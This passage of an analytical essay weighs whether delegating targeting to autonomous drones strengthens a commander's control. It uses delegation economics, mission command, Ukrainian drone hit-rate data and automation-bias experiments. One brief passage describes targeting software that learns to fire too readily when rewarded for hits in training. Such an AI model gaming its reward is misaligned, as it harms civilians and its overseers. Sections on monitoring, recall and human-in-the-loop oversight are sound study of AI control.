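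He also allows that two people can describe the same amplifier differently and both be right. The crane's designer knows that it creates no power, while the man who runs the quay can use it to load ships he couldn't load by hand. Di Nucci describes drones the way the man on the quay would describe the crane. Someone who asks who designed the drone, and what it does when its surroundings change, is looking at it more like the crane's designer.

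### What delegation costs

Ashby's air-conditioners have no aims of their own, but economists have studied delegates who know more than the delegator and want something slightly different. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces the classical model to the economist Bengt Holmström in 1977. The delegator can use what her delegate knows only if she gives him some freedom, but he can use that freedom to get what he wants.

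Suppose the commander has beaten off an attack on the bridge and wants a platoon to pursue the enemy. The right distance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 kilometre. The platoon leader knows the right distance, but the commander doesn't. The platoon leader is also more aggressive than she is, and always prefers to go further than the right distance by an amount *b*. The commander's loss is the square of the gap between the distance the platoon goes and the right distance, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

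She has three options:

1. Decide without the information. Her best guess is 0.5 km, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.
2. Let the platoon leader decide freely. He always goes *b* too far, so her loss is *b*².
3. Let him decide, but forbid him to go beyond 1 − *b*. For *b* up to 0.5, her average loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

The formula for the third option combines two cases. When the right distance is below 1 − 2*b*, the limit doesn't affect the platoon leader, and he goes *b* too far. In the remaining share 2*b* of situations, he stops at the limit. His error there ranges evenly from *b* too far to *b* too short, and its average square is *b*²/3. The average squared error across all situations is therefore (1 − 2*b*)*b*² + 2*b*(*b*²/3), which equals *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

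| Bias *b* (km) | Decide uninformed | Delegate freely | Delegate with a limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

If the platoon leader's bias is only 0.1 km, the commander should delegate, and the limit hardly matters. Once his bias exceeds about 0.29 km, she would do better to guess than to delegate without a limit. At 0.35 km, delegating with a limit is still better than guessing.

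The limit helps because the commander can infer something about the right distance from how far the platoon leader wants to go. With a bias of 0.35 km, he is allowed to go up to 0.65 km, and he wants to go further only when the right distance is above 0.3 km. In those situations, the commander knows only that the right distance is between 0.3 and 1 km. The average is 0.65 km, so stopping him there is her best guess. In other situations, she uses his knowledge and accepts his bias.

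Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, prove that no rule would give the commander a lower average loss than the limit, even a rule that picked distances partly at random. They credit Melumad and Shibano with showing earlier that the limit is the best of the rules without randomness. When the bias reaches 0.5 km, the best rule is to send the platoon 0.5 km whatever its leader reports, so his knowledge is no use to her.

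The model makes the case for setting limits in advance somewhat more precise. A delegate may still be worth using within suitable limits even if the delegator shouldn't trust him with full discretion. Ball and Gao note that the limits should be tighter the more biased he is.

Even here, the answer depends on how one measures match. Suppose the commander counts the pursuit as a success if the platoon stops within 50 metres of the right distance. A platoon leader who has a bias of 0.1 km and is free to choose the distance always goes 100 metres too far, so he never succeeds, whereas her own guess of 0.5 km succeeds one time in ten. If she accepts errors of up to 150 metres, he always succeeds and her guess succeeds three times in ten. In both cases, her average loss is clearly lower when he chooses.

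Instead of delegating or guessing, a superior can ask a better-informed subordinate for advice and then decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares this with delegating and finds that delegating is better as long as the two people's aims don't differ too much relative to how uncertain the superior is.

### From platoon leaders to drones

A platoon leader knows the right answer but tends to act more aggressively than it calls for, whereas a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank has misidentified its target. If the drone's software fires a little too readily and its users know this, a limit can offset that tendency much as it offsets the platoon leader's aggression. But if the drone sometimes fires when it shouldn't and sometimes fails to fire when it should, for reasons nobody has worked out, a limit on distance only restricts where those mistakes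 happen.

The commander also has to know how large the bias is before choosing the limit. Armstrong (1995), in *Delegation and Discretion*, considers a delegator who is unsure of her delegate's tastes. A limit then restrains an untrustworthy delegate but also restricts a trustworthy one. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, shows that a single limit for every delegate can still be best if, roughly speaking, the delegator's losses rise steeply enough. Otherwise she does better to offer different terms and see which ones a delegate picks. A commander might be able to do this with officers, but not with a drone, because it doesn't pick its terms.

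In Ball and Gao's own version, the delegate must make an effort to learn which action is right. The delegator may then want to forbid the action the delegate would choose if he stayed uninformed, to give him more reason to investigate. Under some conditions she even prefers a slightly biased delegate to an unbiased one, because she can make staying uninformed worse for him with less harm to herself. None of this applies to a drone's camera, which collects information without any incentive, although it may apply to the company that tests the drone.

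Economists also disagree about whether a superior should keep a veto, which is a form of intervention. Dessein finds that keeping one typically leaves the superior worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. One plausible reason is that a subordinate who expects a veto will propose what he thinks will pass. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this result with a model in which a veto is better than delegation whenever it discourages the subordinate from proposing bad projects, provided that such projects are likely enough. Neither argument applies easily to a machine that doesn't predict what its operator will approve. A veto over a drone has other drawbacks, mainly that it requires a radio link and the operator's attention.

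Most seriously, the model leaves out changes in the commander's own reasons. It assumes that the right distance depends only on what the platoon leader can see, and that her way of counting losses is fixed before he sets out. But if a ceasefire begins at 1 a.m., the right distance becomes zero, whatever the enemy on the road is doing. A platoon leader who obeys his limit will still advance several hundred metres unless she can reach him.

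## Whether a system can be a delegate in the way a person can

Di Nucci's third claim, in his GAEI essay, is that delegating strengthens control whether the delegate is a person or a system. A human delegate could be a platoon leader who has lost contact with his commander. If the enemy put down their rifles and shouted that the fighting was over, he could work out that she would want him to halt, even though his orders didn't mention a ceasefire.

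Di Nucci supports this claim mainly with examples. His bicycle lock example shows that a system can do a delegated task well, but not that a commander can control a drone by the means she uses to control a lieutenant, or that she can control it without those means.

### Delegation and abdication

Political scientists have had a similar dispute about the United States Congress, which leaves officials to fill in much of the detail of its laws. Many thought this always ends in abdication, with Congress losing its power to the people it appointed. Kiewiet and McCubbins disagree in *The Logic of Delegation* (1991). According to Wikisum's *Kiewiet and McCubbins*, a set of unsigned student notes on the book, they think how Congress delegates matters more than whether it does. Before delegating, Congress can write the terms carefully and screen candidates. Afterwards, it can demand reports and give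 another body the power to block its delegate's actions.

McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, argues that delegation fails only if the delegate's interests conflict with the delegator's and the delegator has no effective check on the delegate. He and Arthur Lupia also argue that delegation can succeed if either the delegator can tell the delegate's good actions from bad ones (the knowledge condition) or the delegate has a reason to take the delegator's welfare into account (the incentive condition).

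A check can work without anyone using it. Officials know that Congress could cut their programmes or end their careers, so they consider its wishes before they act.

The political scientist Peter Feaver applies this approach to armed forces in *Armed Servants* (2003). Soldiers are "working" when they diligently do what civilian leaders want and "shirking" when they don't, even if they are energetically pursuing a goal of their own. Feaver thinks their obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish them. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether his account suits African democracies, describes his six means of monitoring, which range from limiting what civilians delegate to taking the authority back. The punishments he identifies include budget cuts, forced retirement and military justice.

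An army is harder to punish than an office clerk because it is armed. Feaver notes that attempts to punish soldiers have set off coups, and that civilians can punish soldiers only where soldiers accept their authority to do so. Even in the United States, generals have defied presidents. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) uses Douglas MacArthur's insubordination under Harry Truman as one of its two cases.

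### Commanding by intent

The threat of punishment doesn't help a lieutenant decide what to do when his orders no longer fit the situation. Many armies rely on mission command for such cases. A superior sets the goal and leaves subordinates to decide how to reach it. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command, traces the idea to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke. He thought the advantage commanders expect from continually intervening in person is "largely illusory", since they take over other people's work and end up with more than they can do. His view strongly supports Di Nucci's case against the bias for direct control.

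Under mission command, a superior states her intent, which is the purpose of the operation and the situation she wants when it ends. The statement should be short enough for soldiers two levels below her to remember. If a lieutenant's orders stop making sense, he should tell her and propose an alternative. If he can't reach her, the manual requires him to depart from the orders and pursue her intent.

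The manual's examples include the American parachute landing in Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones, and small groups of them attacked whatever enemy positions they found, cut communications and set up roadblocks. Some German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. No plan could have told those groups what to do, but they still did roughly what their generals wanted. (An army manual naturally picks a success, and this one doesn't mention any group that used its freedom badly.)

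Mission command is good evidence that delegating to capable people can strengthen control, but it supports the third claim only if a machine can also act on intent. *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (Bunker, 2020) says the approach is meant solely for people commanding people, because machines don't understand honour, integrity or self-sacrifice. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020), a monograph by an American air force major, calls the same principles a wise approach to using autonomous weapons. But Michael values them partly because they keep the commander as the ultimate decision-maker, which is different from relying on the weapon's initiative.

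An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point proposes giving uncrewed systems a version of the commander's intent that software can turn into tasks. It says existing systems need a rigid plan that they can't change without human input. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* also says such systems cannot yet interpret intent accurately or weigh the moral consequences of their actions.

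The word "yet" matters here, because software can already make sense of a paragraph of ordinary English. Honour may not be essential if a machine without it would do what an honourable soldier does. The harder problem is that the lieutenant also uses knowledge that isn't in the paragraph, including his training, the law, and what he has learned about his commander over months of working for her.

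### Selecting and instructing a drone

Machines compare best with human delegates at the selection stage. A commander judges a lieutenant by his record and a few exercises, and the lieutenant has every reason to seem more diligent than he is. Testers can send a drone down the same road a thousand times, in rain and in darkness, and repeat the tests after each change to its software. Its performance also won't decline through fatigue or inattention. The company selling the drone may still choose tests that flatter it, so buyers can be misled about its abilities, much as a commander can be misled about a lieutenant's diligence.

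The burden of proof can affect how many products a law keeps off the market. McCubbins compares two American laws. One requires a company to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The other required the environmental regulator to prove that a new chemical was harmful before restricting it. By his account, few new medicines reached the American market compared with other countries, while the regulator restricted almost none of some 50,000 chemicals. Similarly, requiring developers to prove that a weapon is reliable would stop more weapons than requiring critics to prove that it is dangerous.

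Experience can build trust in machines too. Michael cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of soldiers who direct air strikes. The soldiers regarded drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of working with drones were more likely to prefer them. But people control drones like the Reaper, so the soldiers may have been learning to trust the crews.

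A great advantage of instructing a drone is that it has no interests of its own in the ordinary sense. It has no career, no friends to avenge and no fear of dying. On McCubbins's view, delegation can fail only where interests conflict, so it seems that delegating to a drone could not fail.

That conclusion is too optimistic. McCubbins assumes that a delegate who shares the delegator's aims will probably choose something she finds satisfactory, but a drone with no conflict of interest can still mistake a bulldozer for a tank. Feaver's account handles this better because it counts competence as part of working. Software can also acquire something like an interest by accident. If its developers reward it for hits in training, it may learn to fire too readily, as an aggressive platoon leader might.

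An order to a lieutenant also leaves most of its limits unstated. A commander who tells him to block a road doesn't add that he mustn't demolish the hospital beside it for rubble. With a drone, somebody must have built in that limit or a more general ability to recognise what people would object to.

### Monitoring, punishing and recalling it

McCubbins distinguishes two ways of monitoring a delegate: a "police patrol", in which the delegator looks for misconduct herself, and a "fire alarm", in which she waits for people affected by it to complain. Drones suit police patrols because they can record everything their sensors detect and have no motive to edit the recording. But if the software learned on its own to recognize tanks, the recording may not show why the drone fired.

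Fire alarms, meaning other people who report misconduct, work less well for a drone than for a person. A lieutenant has a sergeant and thirty soldiers around him, any of whom might object before he does something terrible or report him afterwards. A lone drone has no such witnesses on its own side. Villagers and journalists can report what it does, but usually only after the attack.

The prospect of a court martial may make a lieutenant more careful even if none is ever held, but an ordinary targeting program can't be deterred by the prospect of being scrapped. A drone's owners can still usefully correct it by grounding it, rewriting its software or scrapping it. States can also punish the company that made the drone, which may improve the next version.

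A drone is easier to recall than a person in some conditions and harder in others. With a working link, a drone turns back at once, whereas an army may resist losing authority it has come to enjoy. Without a link, the drone can only follow the rule its designers provided for that situation, such as flying home. A lieutenant out of radio contact might still respond to a flare, a messenger or the sight of his own side retreating. Speed also makes a drone harder to recall. A second article from the Modern War Institute describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority an autonomous system exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene.

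A human delegate can also refuse. Soldiers have a duty to disobey a plainly criminal order, and a lieutenant who refuses his captain's order to shoot prisoners is still obeying the state, which made shooting them a crime. *Agency Theory* includes the remark that a republic is better served by "foolish working" than by "enlightened shirking". The remark concerns foolish orders rather than criminal ones, so it doesn't show that a machine that never refuses is the ideal servant.

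Designers can program a drone to reject certain orders, such as orders to attack any place on a protected list. This might be more dependable than a frightened young soldier's conscience, since many soldiers have obeyed criminal orders. However, the list covers only what its designers thought of, and a commander intent on a crime may be able to have it changed, which would be easier than changing her lieutenant's mind.

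### An order that runs until six

Suppose that at midnight the commander orders a lieutenant to stop armoured vehicles on a road until six, and on another night she gives a drone the same order. Both times, the enemy then jams the radio. At three o'clock, four armoured vehicles come slowly down the road with their hatches open, their guns pointing backwards and a sheet tied to the first one.

The lieutenant's orders don't mention surrender, but he knows that he may not attack people who are surrendering. He also knows that the commander wants to keep enemy armour away from the bridge, and prisoners won't threaten it. He keeps his weapons trained on the vehicles, has the crews climb out, and reports when the radio works again. He could still get this wrong by panicking and firing, or by walking into a trap.

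The drone finds four armoured vehicles on the right road before six and attacks them. It has classified everything correctly, unlike Himmelreich's drone, which misidentified its targets, but nobody had completed the order it received.

A defender of the drone would say that its instructions should have covered surrender, which is predictable in war. Designers could have the drone hold fire on any vehicle with its gun reversed, drop a flare to make the vehicle halt, and attack only if it then drives past a certain milestone. If the sensors can detect these things, the drone might treat the column better than an exhausted lieutenant would.

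But suppose that at four o'clock a medic speeds back up the road in one of the captured vehicles, driving a wounded prisoner to hospital. On the night the lieutenant is in charge, this causes no difficulty, because he sent the medic himself. On the night the drone is in charge, friendly troops further down the road might have sent the medic, and the drone would have no rule for that. Its designers could write one the next day, but they would always be adding rules for things that had already happened. The commander didn't foresee the medic on either night, but she didn't need to when she had delegated to the lieutenant.

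A lieutenant and a drone also need different instructions for cases of doubt. Under the U.S. Army manual, a subordinate who is unsure whether to ask for guidance or seize a fleeting opportunity should act, provided he stays within the commander's intent. It is safer to set an armed drone to hold fire when its software is uncertain. That protects the surrendering crews, but it lets attackers through if they learn to tie sheets to their tanks. The lieutenant has more choices, because he can block the road and accept a surrender. Part of his advantage therefore comes from what a platoon can physically do, and a loudspeaker might give a drone a little of it.

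### A hundred soldiers and a hundred copies

Armies rarely buy just one drone, and drones that run the same software can all fail at once. Suppose that each of 100 soldiers has an independent 2% chance of making a certain serious error on a given night. On average, two of them will err. Now suppose that 100 drones run identical software with a flaw that makes them all err in certain conditions, such as a particular kind of fog, which occur on 2% of nights. The average is still two errors a night, but all 100 drones err on the same nights and none of them err on the others.

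| On a given night | 100 soldiers, independent errors | 100 copies, one shared flaw |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average number of errors | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that nobody errs | 13% | 98% |
| Chance of ten or more errors | about 1 in 30,000 | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 err | practically none | 2% |

On most nights the copies do better, because they make no errors. Whether that makes up for the rare disaster depends on how much harm the errors do. An army can apologise and pay for two wrecked tractors, but a hundred attacks on surrendering columns in one night might prolong a war.

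Copying also weakens the common safeguard of requiring a second opinion. If two soldiers who are each wrong 1 time in 50 must agree before either fires, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 2,500. With two identical drones the chance is still 1 in 50, because they make the same errors. A second opinion helps only if it comes from different software, different sensors or a person.

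The flaw appears by chance on one night in fifty, but an enemy who discovers what triggers it may be able to cause it whenever they like.

The comparison somewhat overstates the drones' disadvantage, because soldiers' errors aren't fully independent. Soldiers may have had the same bad training, used the same wrong map or heard the same rumour about what the enemy does to prisoners. And identical drones won't always err together, since they look at different vehicles from different angles.

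Shared flaws can even help a commander who doesn't launch all her drones at once. If she sends one ahead in the fog and it attacks a tractor, she learns that the other ninety-nine may make the same mistake, and one correction to the software may fix them all. She would learn much less about her other soldiers from one soldier's mistake. But if all the drones are already in the air, shared flaws hurt her because she has no time to learn from the first error.

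### If the machine decides nothing

Defenders of autonomous weapons face a dilemma about whether the drone decides anything. McFarland, on the ICRC blog, denies that an autonomous weapon is a decision-making entity, and Wood agrees. If they are right, the commander has used a complicated tool and hasn't delegated any decision to it. She can't have gained control by handing the choice of target to a better judge, because the drone doesn't judge. If the drone does decide, it is her delegate, but she can't punish it, may be unable to recall it, and has reason to doubt that it understands her unstated wishes.

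Di Nucci could accept the first alternative, since he says he delegates the guarding of his bicycle to a lock, which decides nothing. Guarding a bicycle requires no decisions, but somebody or something has to decide which vehicles to attack. If the drone only carries out a process that people defined, those people made part of that decision. The commander's real delegates are then the developers and the officials who approved their work. They have interests, and their superiors can select, instruct, monitor, punish and dismiss them. Treating them as the delegates restores the ordinary means of control, but it gives up the idea that the system itself is a delegate in the way a person is. The developers may also have finished their work months before the vehicles were on the road.

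Himmelreich offers a way to accept the second alternative. He calls autonomous weapons "merely minimal agents", which can form beliefs, decide and act but can't bear responsibility for what they do. They decide only in the thin sense in which a driverless car decides to stop when a light is about to turn red. He likens them to subordinate soldiers in that a commander can be responsible for their actions. The army manual seems to fit this view, since it says that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. But it also makes subordinates accountable to their commander for how they use that authority. A lieutenant who attacks the wrong column has to answer for it along with his commander, whereas a drone that does the same can't.

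Di Nucci's best reply is that punishment and the rest are only means. Delegators threaten people because people might shirk, but a lock can't shirk, so there is no need to threaten it. McCubbins and Lupia require knowledge or incentives, not both, so a commander who knows from thorough tests what a drone will do may not need to give it incentives. If she can't recall the drone, she must have that knowledge before launch, but she may well have it for a drone that hunts one type of warship in an empty sea.

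Critics can answer that commanders rely on lieutenants largely because commanders don't know what will happen. Tests give knowledge about the situations that testers thought of, and mission command exists for the rest. These critics can even grant McFarland that the machine decides nothing. Somebody ought to decide whether to fire on a particular column, and if the machine doesn't, nobody does, because neither the commander nor the developers ever considered that column.

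Each reply seems right, but about different tasks. A commander choosing between a lieutenant and a drone could ask what she would be counting on the lieutenant to notice without being told. If he only has to shoot down incoming missiles, she may not need him to notice anything else, and the drone may well be the better delegate. But on a road that people might use to surrender, she would be counting on him to notice a great deal.

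## What the record of drones and automated weapons shows

Ukraine has put the comparison from the hypothetical hundred-drone example into practice. Its most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from its camera until it hits something and explodes. Some now carry a module that takes over steering for the last part of the flight, after the pilot has picked a target.

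### Hit rates in Ukraine

The most detailed figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's study for the Washington think tank CSIS, which Breaking Defense (2025) covered. The study puts the success rate at around 10 to 20 per cent for drones flown by hand and 70 to 80 per cent for drones that finish the approach automatically. Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several agreed on these rates, but she gives no tally of launches and hits, and some interviewees work for companies that sell such systems.

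There are two good reasons to expect the module to help. Russian jammers often protect only the 200 or 300 metres around a valuable vehicle, so they cut the pilot off just when precise steering matters most. A module can typically lock on from about a kilometre away, outside the jamming, and doesn't need a radio link after that. The pilot's picture may also arrive two or three seconds late. A lorry at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot chasing it is aiming at where it used to be.

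How much the module helps depends on the skill of the pilot who was flying without it. Front-line operators told Bondar that missions with small FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent. The Christian Science Monitor cites a Ukrainian official who gave Reuters a higher figure for ordinary units in July 2024.

| Who gave the figure | Flown by hand | Automatic final approach |
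|---|---|---|
| Officials and companies, in CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Front-line operators, in CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for the highly skilled | No figure |
| Ukrainian official, in The Christian Science Monitor | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (a prediction) |

Di Nucci assumes that people delegate to something better at the task than they are. A module that succeeds 75 per cent of the time seems to meet that condition for both a beginner who hits 10 per cent of the time and a pilot who hits 40 per cent of the time. The beginner gains far more, because the module succeeds more than seven times as often as the beginner but not quite twice as often as the other pilot. The beginner can also learn to use the automatic functions in a day or less.

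Nobody assigned the modules at random, either. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. With so few AI-enhanced drones available, units may have saved them for suitable targets or given them to their better crews, and either choice would make the modules look more effective than they are.

In September 2026, seven companies entered drones in a more formal test, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of the seven teams passed, which required two hits in at most three attempts.

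The test results give the earlier figures some support. If every attempt is independent, a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. If all seven drones were that accurate, six or more would pass only about one time in sixteen. If all seven hit 75 per cent of the time, six or more would pass about seven times in ten. But the ministry doesn't mention any jamming in the test, any drones flown by hand for comparison, or any other vehicles that the drones might have hit by mistake.

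The ministry also announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. The increase is in the number of hits, so it could have come from Ukraine using ten times as many of the drones with no change in their accuracy.

Success rates also change as the enemy adapts. The Sun Journal reports that Russian jamming made even the American Excalibur shell less useful, though it guides itself by GPS and doesn't need a pilot. In 2026, Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* described a Ukrainian long-range drone that might be recovering some of its effectiveness after a "long and steep decline". GPS jamming doesn't affect a module that steers by camera, but the Russians can use decoys and camouflage against it, and developers have to keep retraining the software. The 70 to 80 per cent success rate that Bondar's interviewees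 agreed on may therefore now be too high or too low.

### What counts as a hit

Ukrainian forces expect a drone that steers itself on the final approach to strike within a "reasonable radius". It will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily the thin armour at the back, so some hits disable the tank without destroying it. For a commander who wants the tank out of action, this is close enough to what she intended.

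If 75 in a hundred drones hit their targets, the other 25 may have crashed in a field, failed to explode or struck a civilian vehicle, and CSIS gives no breakdown. One company's software in the study can recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, and has a precision of roughly 90 centimetres. That figure measures how close a drone comes to the thing it is aiming at, not how often it aims at the wrong thing.

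Delegating the final approach, then, very probably increases control as measured by match, though nobody can say exactly by how much. The pilot also seems to lose little ability to intervene. With VGI-9, which manufacturers described to Bondar as one of the most widely used targeting systems, the pilot confirms the target by eye and locks on to it. The pilot can still nudge the drone afterwards if the link is working. If it isn't, a pilot flying by hand couldn't have called the drone off either.

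This is good evidence for Di Nucci, but it concerns flying. A person chose the target in each of these attacks, so the figures don't show how delegating that choice affects a commander's control.

### Drones that search an area

Ukraine comes closer to delegating the choice with the Hornet, an American-made loitering munition. It has a range of more than 200 kilometres and an optical system that can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Nick Brown, an expert at the defence publisher Janes, said Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area and then use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

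If that is how Ukraine uses them, its forces set an area and a class of target and let the software pick the individual lorries. But the Ministry of Defence says that a human makes the decision to strike. Both statements could be true if an operator approves each target over a radio link, or if the ministry counts the order to launch as the decision. Brown's remark describes what the Hornet can do, but not how often anyone uses it this way.

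*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces deployed more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting, according to an unnamed defence source who spoke to Janes. That is enough use to study, but the article gives no hit rate. So there are rough success rates for drones whose targets people choose, but only a number of launches for the Hornet, which may choose its own.

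### Air defence crews and their machines

Defenders of automation often respond to worries about error by proposing to put a person in charge who can overrule the machine. Air defence crews have worked this way for decades, and in two well-known disasters they made opposite mistakes.

In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automatic tracking and in the equipment meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. It describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Established practice made things worse because it defaulted towards the automatic settings.

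People commonly cite such accidents as cases of automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses army and navy air defence incidents as one of its three case studies, alongside Tesla's Autopilot and aviation accidents. But a crew who rely on the automatic settings because that is their army's established practice aren't necessarily showing a bias of their own. The people who shaped that practice had trusted the machine too much before any aircraft appeared. In Wood's terms, the mistake lay partly in the policy loop, where he thinks control over such a weapon resides. This is consistent with his account, which requires the people who make the rules to understand the machine's weaknesses, but it suggests that professional armed forces can fail to meet that requirement.

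The crew of the American cruiser Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with a wrong one. On this account, the airliner would have been safer if the crew had deferred to the system.

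Someone who can overrule a machine improves on it only if she is right more often than the machine when they disagree. That depends on what information she has that the machine lacks, and on whether she has time to examine it. We can't infer how often crews are right from the Patriot and Vincennes cases, because when a crew correctly overrules a false alarm, no disaster follows and far fewer people hear about it.

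### Experiments on following advice

Researchers can count both kinds of error in experiments. In the largest military experiment, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft, then judged ten more. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were partly or wholly hidden.

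After most of these judgements, participants received a second opinion and could change their answer. They were told that the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an algorithm, the likelihood of switching was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand the technology, while people with more know when to doubt it.

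Switching isn't necessarily a mistake, though. The participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is more or less guessing loses very little by taking advice, even from an algorithm still in testing. Measuring automation bias requires looking at what people do when the advice is wrong and they could have known it was.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the chance of following the algorithm when it was wrong was about 18 per cent for the survey group and 8 per cent for the cadets.

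How well the adviser had been tested also mattered more to the cadets. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases for a well-tested adviser, human or machine, and in 4.6 per cent for one still in testing. The young people from the general public made almost no distinction between the two levels of testing.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people are much more likely to distrust a machine than to trust it too much. The 45 per cent figure is probably far too high. The researchers count a cadet as following the advice if he switched his answer, and as rejecting it if he did not. An algorithm gave the advice in four of the nine versions of each round, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds should have produced about 524 trials with an algorithm. The researchers count 516, which suggests that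 they included nearly all of them. If so, a cadet who correctly answered "enemy", learned that the algorithm agreed, and kept his answer was counted as rejecting its advice.

The finding about wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because anyone who switched to a wrong answer did follow the algorithm's bad advice. It has other limits. The cadets volunteered, and they were already better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right against 52 per cent for the public (the model adjusts for this). The researchers suspect that military training made the difference but can't prove it. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

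A more serious problem is that the algorithm in the experiment was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator whose software has been right about the last five hundred vehicles has much less reason to check the next one than a cadet in a twelve-minute survey. The experiment may therefore understate how often soldiers would follow a good system the few times it fails.

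In an Israeli study that came closer to real conditions, researchers built a replica of a targeting system the military uses and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the personnel tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, they distrusted it less and evaluated it more thoughtfully.

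These results count against the idea that soldiers simply approve whatever the software suggests. But one reader of Schneier's post reasonably asked whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. Another reader, summarising the paper, said that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If that is right, a person in the loop brings her feelings about the enemy to the decision as well as her judgement.

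People can also distrust a machine and rely on it at the same time. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online experiment in which people checked facts with the help of AI predictions. Participants gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but they put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction.

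Di Nucci would presumably welcome this, since full delegation works better here than having a person check everything. It is harder to apply to weapons. The drone that attacked the surrendering column in the last section could have correctly classified the vehicles as armoured with high confidence. In that case, a policy of sending only uncertain cases to a person would have left the decision to attack the crews to the drone.

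### Recommended targets in Gaza and Iran

Over-reliance is a particular worry for software that recommends targets to people. These systems aren't drones and don't fire weapons. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it rather than from increasing autonomy.

Kahn and colleagues treat it as settled that Israel used two such systems in Gaza, called Gospel and Lavender, to generate recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants. How carefully people checked the results is still disputed. The paper on the Israeli experiment, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, states that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. It also repeats reports that many operators, who formally had to approve or reject each suggestion,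 gave approval "in as little as 20 seconds".

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that people approved targets within seconds were probably wrong. They cite a 2024 Washington Post article and say that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders had decided to require. Both accounts come from press reports, and neither is an official record of how long people spent on each target or how many they rejected.

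If officers approved names after a glance, as one version has it, they were in the loop but contributed almost nothing. This is Wood's example of people handing their judgement over to software. One officer spending 20 seconds on each target could review 37,000 in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take more than 6,000 hours, so an army in a hurry has a strong reason to keep them short.

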